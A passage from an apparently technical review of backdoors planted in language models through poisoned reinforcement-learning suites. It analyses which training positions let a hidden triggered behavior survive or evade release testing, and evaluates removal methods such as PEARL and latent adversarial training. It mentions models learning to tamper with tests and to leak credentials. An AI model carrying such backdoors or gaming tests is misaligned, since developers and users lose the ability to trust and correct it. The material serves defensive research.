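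Z.ai's recipe would make the trigger fairly likely to occur, since it reuses tasks from the earlier stages. A compromised task in the reasoning mixture could return in the distillation stage alongside the checkpoint that had learned from it. Choosing teachers by benchmark score could also favor a compromised checkpoint, because a compromised suite that taught its subject well would raise its checkpoint's score. These are inferences from the method, and testing them would require planting a behavior, letting later suites weaken it and then distilling. A developer can reduce the risk by using teacher checkpoints saved before any outside suite joined the training, or by keeping that suite's tasks out of the distillation prompts.

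### What later stages did to earlier skills

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of Nemotron-Cascade, measured how much of each skill remained after every training stage. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and then on following instructions. The search and shop stages began with SFT on successful attempts, to teach the model to call tools, and continued with reinforcement learning. The other two stages used only reinforcement learning. The paper mentions a safety stage at the end of the pipeline but gives no results for it.

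The table shows accuracy or success rates after each stage.

| Stage just finished | Mathematics | Search | Shop service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 25.8% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 43.3% |
| Search | 23.3% | 45.2% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| Shop service | 6.0% | 14.6% | 34.0% | 41.3% |
| Instructions | 10.2% | 33.5% | 29.6% | 84.8% |

Each skill peaked right after its own training stage. Search training barely hurt mathematics, but shop training wiped out nearly all the gains in both mathematics and search. Instruction training then restored some of those gains, although it included no mathematics or search tasks.

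Some of that recovery may be a gain that instruction training would give any model. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model on each task separately, instruction training alone raised its search score from 13.3% to 26.4%. The mathematics scores are better evidence that a dormant skill returned, because instruction training alone took the base model's score from 6.5% to zero, while in the sequence the score rose from 6.0% to 10.2%. This evidence is still weak, since the gain is small and the test has only 30 problems. If implanted behaviors act like skills, one could fade under one suite and partly return under the next.

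SFT seems to have done most of the overwriting. It changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. Wang and colleagues also checked how often later checkpoints would choose the same next token as the mathematics-trained model had in its own answers. At tokens where the mathematics model had been uncertain, the match rate fell to 73.8% after SFT on search and stayed there through the reinforcement learning that followed. It fell to 67.2% after SFT for the shop, and reinforcement learning again left it unchanged. The software agents' backdoors had faded in the same way. The shop result also shows that tool training that opens with SFT can be destructive, even if a developer thinks of it as a reinforcement learning stage.

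Three ways of recovering lost skills after the fourth stage had quite different results.

| Added after the last stage | Mathematics | Search | Shop service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2% | 33.5% | 29.6% | 84.8% |
| Distillation from the four checkpoints | 21.3% | 45.2% | 27.7% | 84.6% |
| SFT on answers from four specialists | 22.3% | 48.3% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Averaging the weights of the four checkpoints | 14.8% | 39.0% | 11.8% | 74.6% |

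Distillation returned the search score to exactly its earlier peak and lowered other scores only slightly. It could plausibly also restore a behavior that the same checkpoint had learned, if the prompts call for it. Averaging the weights cut the shop score by more than half, so a behavior that only one of several merged models had learned might weaken in the same way.

Wang and colleagues ran the stages in only one order, to imitate a realistic curriculum. They found that a stage's effect depends on the kind of stage, but they didn't test what would happen if the shop stage came first.

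### Changing the order of two stages

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, varied the stages around distillation. They distilled a 14-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and tested it mostly on mathematics. Giving the student a short round of SFT first raised its accuracy under distillation from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented a later decline.

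Preparing the student with reinforcement learning made it much stronger. It started distillation at 38.5%, within four points of the teacher, but finished at 28.4%. The same distillation left a student with no preparation at 29.2%, so distillation had undone nearly all the benefit of the reinforcement learning. The prepared student kept moving closer to the teacher as its score fell.

The opposite order, distillation followed by reinforcement learning, worked well. It reached higher accuracy than reinforcement learning after SFT, even when both started from about the same level, and the advantage grew with more training. This doesn't directly compare the two orders, because the baseline was SFT followed by reinforcement learning, not reinforcement learning followed by distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Meta found a similar benefit when it placed distillation from a larger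 model between SFT and reinforcement learning.

The decline from 38.5% is the most useful result for implanted behaviors because it shows that distillation from a teacher that never took part in the reinforcement learning can erase much of what that training taught. A behavior learned from reward might disappear the same way, at least on the kinds of prompt the distillation covers.

### Four positions for a compromised suite

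Suppose a vendor sells a suite whose scoring rewards an unwanted behavior when a trigger is present. The developer can place the suite in any of four positions.

| Position | What the attacker must know or control | Stages the behavior must survive | Would those stages meet the trigger? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a sequence | Which triggers later tasks are unlikely to contain | Later suites, any SFT between them, the safety stage | Rarely if it is an odd string, more often if it is an ordinary feature | Test right after the suite, before building on it |
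| Last before the safety stage | That the suite runs late, and what the safety data cover | The safety stage | Probably not, though safety data may contain the same kind of request | Extend safety training to agent tasks |
| After the safety stage | That no corrective stage follows | None, unless distillation follows | No | Use only its own suites there, or repeat the safety stage |
| Mixed throughout | Nothing about the order, but the mixture must include enough of the tasks | Whatever follows the mixed run | Only in the suite's own tasks, which reward the behavior | Track each suite separately, and retrain without suspect ones |

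A backdoor planted in an early suite has to survive more later training than one planted in a late suite, but much of that training may never include the trigger and so put no direct pressure on the backdoor. If the trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in a million and five later suites have 100,000 different prompts each, there is a 61% chance that none of those prompts contains it.

A bigger risk for the attacker is that a developer starts again from earlier weights. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek, after a round of reinforcement learning, returned to the original base model and trained it by SFT on about 800,000 answers. Anything the earlier stages had taught could then reach the final model only through those answers. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that Z.ai also replaced its initial SFT data with answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, then resumed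 reinforcement learning. As in the goblin case, reused answers pass on a habit only if it appears in them.

A behavior without a trigger can benefit from being taught early. When a coding suite teaches a model to tamper with tests, later coding suites will reward tampering if their tests are weak and punish it if their tests are sound, so the outcome depends on how carefully other vendors built their suites.

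What an attacker needs in the position just before the safety stage depends on what that stage covers and how long it lasts. Z.ai's conversation stage covers writing, question answering, role-playing and translation, so a trigger inside a software repository would rarely appear there. Preference training took about 800 steps in the first Nemotron-Cascade, while Yang and colleagues used about 30 and added a KL penalty to protect the model's other skills. A stage as light as theirs might remove much less than the full DPO runs that erased planted jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's developers finish with a light stage of reinforcement learning on safety and style, which includes some science and coding tasks to preserve reasoning. Those tasks could somewhat weaken a visible coding habit, but not a hidden one.

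Some published pipelines place suites after safety-related training. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the preference stage includes safety data, and three more kinds of task follow it. A behavior taught by a compromised suite in one of those places has to survive little or no later training. Such a suite is also the easiest to investigate, because the developer has a checkpoint from just before it and can discard the last stage without repeating any others. Removing an early suite takes far more work, since every later stage has to run again.

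In a mixed run, the attacker doesn't need to know the order of the suites, because the compromised tasks keep returning until the run ends, as they did in Guo and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. Training on the other suites does little to weaken the behavior, because GRPO compares attempts only at the same task. Mixing also removes the checkpoints that would isolate a single suite. A developer who suspected that one of 20 suites was compromised would need 20 training runs to leave out each in turn, or five if they halved the set of suspects each time. Both methods require a test that reveals the behavior.

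Wang and colleagues propose a system that would make the search easier, although they designed it to prevent forgetting. They freeze a shared model, train a small adapter for each kind of task, and select an adapter according to the tools and instructions in the current conversation. The system scored 32.9% on shop service and 49.7% on search, close to the scores of models trained on each task alone. A developer could delete the adapter trained on a suspect suite without retraining the others. Until it was deleted, the compromised adapter would still work as the attacker intended in its own environment.

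A vendor that supplies two suites to the same pipeline, or one suite and some preference data, could also split the poison between training stages, as Sanderson and colleagues did.

### A worked example

Multiplying survival rates gives a rough idea of how much position matters. If a behavior has success rate $R_0$ right after stage $p$, and each later stage $k$ leaves a fraction $s_k$ of it, the final rate is

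$$R = R_0 \prod_{k>p} s_k.$$

An example pipeline runs suite A, a short round of SFT to teach tool use, suite B, a safety stage that uses DPO, and suite C, in that order. For the share of a trained behavior that survives each stage, we assume 0.2 for SFT, which is the share of the backdoor that survived in the 7B software agent. We assume 1 for task reinforcement learning, which left the same agent's rate unchanged. Clean DPO brought the jailbreaks in Sanderson and colleagues' models to near zero, so we assume 0.01 to allow for a small undetected remainder.

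DPO had almost no effect on the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data, so the last column assumes that safety training does not change the behavior and uses 1. Every row starts at a rate of 100%.

| Where the compromised suite runs | Later stages | Safety training opposes the behavior | Safety training does not oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | SFT, suite B, DPO, suite C | 0.2 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2% | 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 20% |
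| Suite B | DPO, suite C | 0.01 × 1 = 1% | 1 × 1 = 100% |
| Suite C | None | 100% | 100% |
| All three suites mixed, between SFT and DPO | DPO | 0.01 = 1% | 1 = 100% |

These rates come from different models, and researchers planted all the behaviors through SFT or pretraining documents, not through reward. The result illustrates the reasoning but is not a prediction of what would happen with a real compromised suite.

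On these numbers, the order of the suites makes no difference by itself. Suite A does worse than suite B only because a round of SFT comes between them. The outcome depends on how many SFT and preference stages follow the compromised suite, and on whether those stages oppose the behavior.

That conclusion depends on task reinforcement learning removing none of the backdoor, a result that comes from a very mild run. With the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest model kept about 76% of its backdoor through a stronger round of GRPO. At that rate, six later suites would leave 19%, about the same as one round of SFT. A long sequence of demanding suites could therefore weaken an early backdoor considerably.

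Multiplication also assumes that each stage removes the same share of the behavior whatever the starting rate. The 7B agent's chance of misbehaving fell from 99.998% to 20%, a shift of about −12.3 in log-odds. The jailbreaks that Guo and colleagues planted through reward reached an average of only 69%. Multiplying 69% by 0.2 gives 14%, but the same log-odds shift would leave about 0.001%. The log-odds calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because it treats every prompt as equally likely to trigger the behavior, which is rarely true. Even so, a behavior that reward has taught only moderately well may be much easier to erase than the table suggests.

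### What limits the advantage of a good position

A suite that comes late in training gives the behavior less time to fade, but also leaves it at full strength when the developer tests the model for release. Those tests are most likely to catch behaviors without a trigger, since ordinary tests won't set off a rare trigger. They may also reveal side effects, such as the loss of coding ability in Zhan and colleagues' 30B agent. Damage from an early suite may be gone by release, because later training can restore ordinary skills, as it did in Syros and colleagues' coding agents. An attacker worried about being caught might therefore prefer an early position, even though the behavior has to last longer.

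Training on one vendor's suite can change a model's habits well outside that suite's tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports the results of training NVIDIA's model on five task sets from the data company Surge AI, one set at a time. A set made up entirely of single-turn requests raised the model's score on a multi-turn benchmark by 8.3 points. After training on a set about tool use, the share of tasks on an office automation benchmark in which the model never opened the inbox or the chat program fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

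Transfer still has limits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, shop training raised the base model's success in telecom customer service, which it had never practiced, from 17.5% to 46.8%, but its mathematics score stayed at about 6%. A backdoor only has to work where its trigger appears, though, and an attacker could choose a trigger that belongs to the same kind of work as the suite.

The attacker's greatest difficulty may be that vendors seldom know where in the training order a developer will put their suite. Developers usually publish the order only after training, if at all, and NVIDIA changed its order between two versions of the same model. A vendor can still make a reasonable guess from the suite's subject. In the table of published orders, the software engineering stages all come after the main reasoning suites, either because their rollouts are slow or because the developer wants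 specialized skills to come last.

If a vendor doesn't know the order, its expected rate is the average over the possible positions. If its suite is equally likely to be A, B or C in the worked example, the expected rate is about 34% for a behavior that safety training opposes, and nearly all of that comes from the chance of being in position C. If the developer puts only its own suites after the safety stage, the expected rate drops to 0.6%. For a behavior that safety training does not oppose, the same precaution lowers the rate only from 73% to 60%.

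## Deliberate removal and how long it lasts

Later training stages weaken an implanted behavior only as a side effect. A developer who has noticed the behavior can train against it directly, but then needs to know whether it will return as training continues. The fullest test of this, by He and colleagues, used two model organisms that learned their faults through SFT, so it leaves open whether a fault learned from reward would be harder to remove.

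### Two faults and the methods tried against them

The hint-following model was trained on hints in four forms: fake grading code, a metadata field, an expert's supposed opinion and a system note. The written reasoning in its training examples mentions the hint partway through, adopts the hinted answer and then continues like an ordinary solution. The other model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterward, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with 1.5% for the original GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

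To correct the hint-following model, He and colleagues could target the fault directly, using 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the correct answer. The code-trained model had no trigger to target, so they used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

They compared several methods. SFT trained the model on the good answers. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the bad examples while training normally on clean ones. GRPO rewarded correct answers and penalized the hinted ones, or used the judge's score for the code-trained model. The fourth method was their own, prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL), which extends GRPO:

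1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt from the faulty model and keep those that misbehave.
2. Cut the kept answers off at random points.
3. Have the model in training continue from the cuts, as well as answer the prompt from scratch.
4. Score only the new text, and compare each continuation only with others from the same cut.

As a control, prefix-SFT used the same cut-off openings but trained the model to follow them with a fixed correction sentence and a good answer.

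He and colleagues judged each method on how much it reduced the behavior immediately, how well the reduction lasted under more training and how much general ability the model kept. The table shows how much each method immediately reduced hint-following, along with accuracy on the hinted questions. The hint-following rate covers only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B follows hint | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Qwen3-4B follows hint | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
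|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Faulty | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| After SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| After gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| After prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| After GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| After SFT, then GRPO | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

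After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B almost never gave the hinted answer, but it almost never gave the correct one either, so the hint-following rate alone is not enough to judge a method. PEARL did best overall, though its lead over SFT on GPT-OSS-20B was only about four or five questions out of the 200 in each test. In a separate check on 30 hinted questions, He and colleagues looked for correct answers whose reasoning still pointed to the hinted option. These made up 33% of the faulty model's correct answers and at most 7% after any of the methods, so the corrective training had changed the reasoning as well as the final answer.

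### Why GRPO failed on the smaller model

GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B and also cut accuracy on questions without hints. He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of contrast among the attempts. This fits their findings that GRPO worked after a round of SFT and that PEARL worked without one. But they did not test the explanation directly by counting how many groups of attempts contained both honest and hinted answers.

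Their figures cast some doubt on this explanation. The faulty Qwen model answered 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, and the faulty GPT-OSS model 14.0%. If every question were equally hard, a group of four attempts would contain at least one correct answer 34% of the time for Qwen ($1 - 0.903^4$) and 45% of the time for GPT-OSS. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures come from each model's most likely answer, and GRPO samples more widely. The difference between the two models is modest, yet GRPO worked well on GPT-OSS. PEARL's success is also hard to explain by contrast alone. Its cut-off openings all come from answers that ended up following the hint, so early in training the continuations should vary less than fresh attempts.

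The scoring may also have contributed. Under GRPO, the hinted answer scored −1 and any other wrong answer scored −0.2. In a group with three hinted answers and one other wrong answer, the other wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get. PEARL dropped these other wrong answers from training. This difference could explain why GRPO damaged accuracy, but not why the model kept following hints. Running GRPO with PEARL's scoring would separate the two explanations.

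If a model has learned to tamper with faulty tests, a developer who repairs the tests may likewise need some SFT on honest solutions before GRPO can help.

### What happened under more training

He and colleagues first trained the corrected models further on the data that had created the fault. With 500 examples, hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 10% for every method they report. With 2,000, it rose to 35.5% after SFT, 36.3% after GRPO and 21.8% after PEARL. They did not train an untouched model on the same 2,000 examples, so it is unclear whether the old habit returned or the model learned it again.

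Plain SFT outlasted PEARL in one case, on Qwen3-4B. Both methods held hint-following to about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model followed hints much less often than the PEARL model. He et al. suggest that SFT benefited from data aimed directly at the hints. This doesn't fully explain the result, because PEARL trained on the same hinted questions, and the same data gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. SFT also gave the model written, honest solutions to copy, which may have helped the smaller model more.

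The test of the code-trained model includes an untouched model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers as training on insecure code continued. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a short round of SFT first.

| Model | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
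| Corrected by prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Corrected by GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All four corrected models picked up the misbehavior more slowly than the untouched one. The corrective training seems to have made them harder to corrupt, perhaps because it contained 500 safe answers that the untouched model never saw. He and colleagues call the SFT correction fragile, but if it had only made the fault dormant, the corrected models should have picked up the misbehavior faster than the untouched one.

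PEARL's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. The round of SFT made both reinforcement learning methods worse on this fault. Without that round, GRPO with 24 attempts per prompt, as many as PEARL used, reached only 1.5% after 18,000 bad examples, and PEARL reached 0.1%. Most of the gain over SFT therefore came from reinforcement learning itself. The same model scored answers during training and graded the tests, which could have inflated both methods' results, but the ranking stayed the same when He and colleagues used other judges and 48 new questions.

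The other test used 6,000 mathematics and programming examples unrelated to either fault. In GPT-OSS-20B, hint-following rose from 6.6% to 12.4% in the GRPO model and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model, and reached 11.1% in the SFT model. Broad misalignment did not return, and in the SFT model it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

In this test, the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to correct went from following 74.8% of hints to 5.2%, and He and colleagues do not explain why. The reasoning examples may have taught honest working in the same way as an SFT round. If so, the low rates in the other Qwen models after this training are weak evidence that their corrections lasted. Training the faulty model on the reasoning data without first correcting it would test this.

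For the code-trained model, He and colleagues do not report a test with prompts that resemble the original training. The model could therefore still misbehave on such prompts despite PEARL's near-zero rates, as Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4o, which still misbehaved under a code-format prompt after corrective training.

### Why shallow suppression returns easily

PEARL, by He and colleagues, is designed around a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model may learn not to begin a harmful answer without learning to stop once it has begun. If so, further training can bring back harmful answers just by teaching the model to begin them again.

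Suppose a model writes the opening of a bad answer with probability $o$, then continues at each of the next 20 steps with probability $c$. The chance of a complete bad answer is $o\,c^{20}$. The table uses invented values.

| Correction | Opening $o$ | Carrying on $c$ | Complete bad answer | If later training restores $o$ to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Shallow | 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 90% |
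| Deep | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 11% |

Right after correction, the shallow and deep models would both look nearly clean. Training on complete bad answers would also raise $c$ again, but it would have to do so at 20 points instead of one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce shallow corrections because once the model has mostly stopped starting bad answers, it encounters few half-finished ones. GRPO can only act on behavior that appears in the rollouts, so PEARL supplies cut-off openings of bad answers to make that behavior appear. With eight rollouts per group and no SFT beforehand, the model trained with GRPO without these openings drifted to 3.2% misalignment after 18,000 bad examples, while the model trained with PEARL using two openings per prompt stayed at or below 0.3%.

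Exposure to bad openings was not enough to make the correction last, however. Prefix-SFT used them too, and its hint-following rate still rose to 35.4% after 2,000 bad examples, the same as after plain SFT. PEARL's correction may have lasted longer because PEARL rewarded any recovery the model found for itself, whereas Prefix-SFT taught one fixed way of recovering. He and colleagues measured behavior, though, and did not examine how the models had changed internally.

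### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training requires finding prompts that set off the behavior, and in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments it only made the model better at recognizing the trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, avoided this search by changing the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Any trigger acts through these activations, so changing them might imitate a trigger that nobody has found.

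Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the activations the model computes from prompt $x$, and let $g_\theta$ turn them into an answer. For each prompt there is a good answer $y$ and a bad one $\tilde y$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the bad answer most likely, then trains the model to give the good answer despite it:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

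Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on an answer, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The developer needs a rough idea of the bad behavior to supply $\tilde y$, but does not need to know the trigger.

In one of the few removal experiments on behaviors taught by reward, Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models with backdoors planted by reinforcement learning from human preferences. The models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers applied 1,024 steps of DPO on ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness data, with and without LAT, and evaluated the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores.

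DPO alone mostly failed to remove the backdoors. In one model the score on triggered prompts rose only from −12.9 to −8.7, and in another the backdoor got slightly stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the improvement as little or none, although two of the models improved by more than five points. Adding LAT raised the first model's score to 2.7, compared with 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still had some effect. In the least successful case, the scores were about 0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it.

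Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO reduced SFT-planted jailbreaks to near zero, so these results fit the idea that backdoors planted with reward are harder to remove than those planted with SFT. But the two studies used different models and planting methods, and neither planted the same backdoor with both SFT and reward.

The backdoor experiment did not test whether the backdoor returned after removal. The closest evidence on durability is a separate experiment in which Sheshadri and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then trained it on two examples of the removed material, repeated up to 20 times. On average, the model regained 74.7% of the lost knowledge after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with LAT. All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

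### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They continued pretraining Llama and Qwen models on web text containing eight triggers, each made of three unusual words. The planted behaviors were switching to French or German, writing about something good or bad, using all capitals or all lowercase, and producing one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger appeared in about 500 texts. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model briefly on about 200 new texts in which an ordinary continuation followed that trigger.

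In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either capitalization backdoor. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, stayed almost fully active no matter which of the other six backdoors Bouger and colleagues removed. A control model trained on the same kind of text without any trigger kept all its backdoors. In the Gaperon models, which had the French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, removing one removed the other.

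Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer by how similarly two removals change the model. For each component, they measured how far its activations shifted on text containing the target trigger, then added up the differences between the two removals:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{\,\ell} - \bar d_j^{\,\ell}\big|.$$

Here $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the average shift that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$. Suppose removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. A removal that shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0 has a distance of 0.2 from it, and one that shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 has a distance of 1.0. The first removal is much more likely to suppress the French backdoor too. In the Llama and Qwen models, the distance and the remaining attack success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance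 passed a threshold, then dropped sharply.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. All eight triggers had the same form, so the model may only have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. An attacker could choose a different form or, as the researchers acknowledge, design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes. Developers also cannot compute the distance for an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires the backdoor's trigger. The main experiments do not test whether the suppressed backdoors come back.

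Removing a trigger may also leave other inputs that produce the same behavior. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that look unlike the original trigger but push the model's internal features in the same direction. Defenses that had neutralized the original trigger often failed to block these inputs. The researchers recommend that defenses target the direction itself.

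### Searching for the trigger first

Another approach is to search for the trigger, reconstruct it, and then train against it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did this in models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. After the search found a trigger, 600 steps of training on the model's own outputs to 512 ordinary prompts cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. Attackers who tried to evade the search by limiting the trigger's effect on the model's initial predictions also weakened the attack, in one case reducing its success rate from 82% to 6%. These results are encouraging, but masked diffusion models work differently from the models in the other experiments.

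*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers. It did better than four other defenses, but attacks still succeeded at rates ranging from 8% for inserted sentences to 29% for triggers based on sentence structure. Li and colleagues found that defenses designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Some newer methods skip the search for triggers by assuming the defender already knows them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, gives the defender both the trigger and the rule for inserting it.

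### The limit of targeted training

Every approach requires the developer to know or guess something about the behavior.

| Approach | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| SFT, GRPO or PEARL against a triggered behavior | Prompts that contain the trigger, and a way to recognize a good answer |
| GRPO or PEARL against a behavior without a trigger | A judge that can recognize the behavior |
| LAT | Examples of roughly the right kind of bad answer |
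| Removing a known backdoor to weaken others | A known backdoor similar enough to the hidden one |
| Reconstructing the trigger | A search that covers the right kind of trigger |

PEARL needs samples of the bad behavior, so it depends on knowing how to elicit it. For the code-trained model, an average of six out of 50 sampled answers per prompt were bad enough to use, and 96% of prompts yielded at least one. If a hidden behavior appeared in only one answer in 1,000, 50 samples would include it on about 5% of prompts. If it appeared only with an unknown trigger, the samples would contain no examples of it, and PEARL would reduce to ordinary GRPO on prompts where the model already behaves well.

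A developer who has not noticed the behavior can still train on general safety data, and LAT broadens its effect by simulating triggers. But LAT trains only against the kinds of bad answers in its data. Examples of harmful advice might weaken a jailbreak backdoor, but they are unlikely to stop the model from leaking credentials during a coding task unless the data also includes examples of such leaks.
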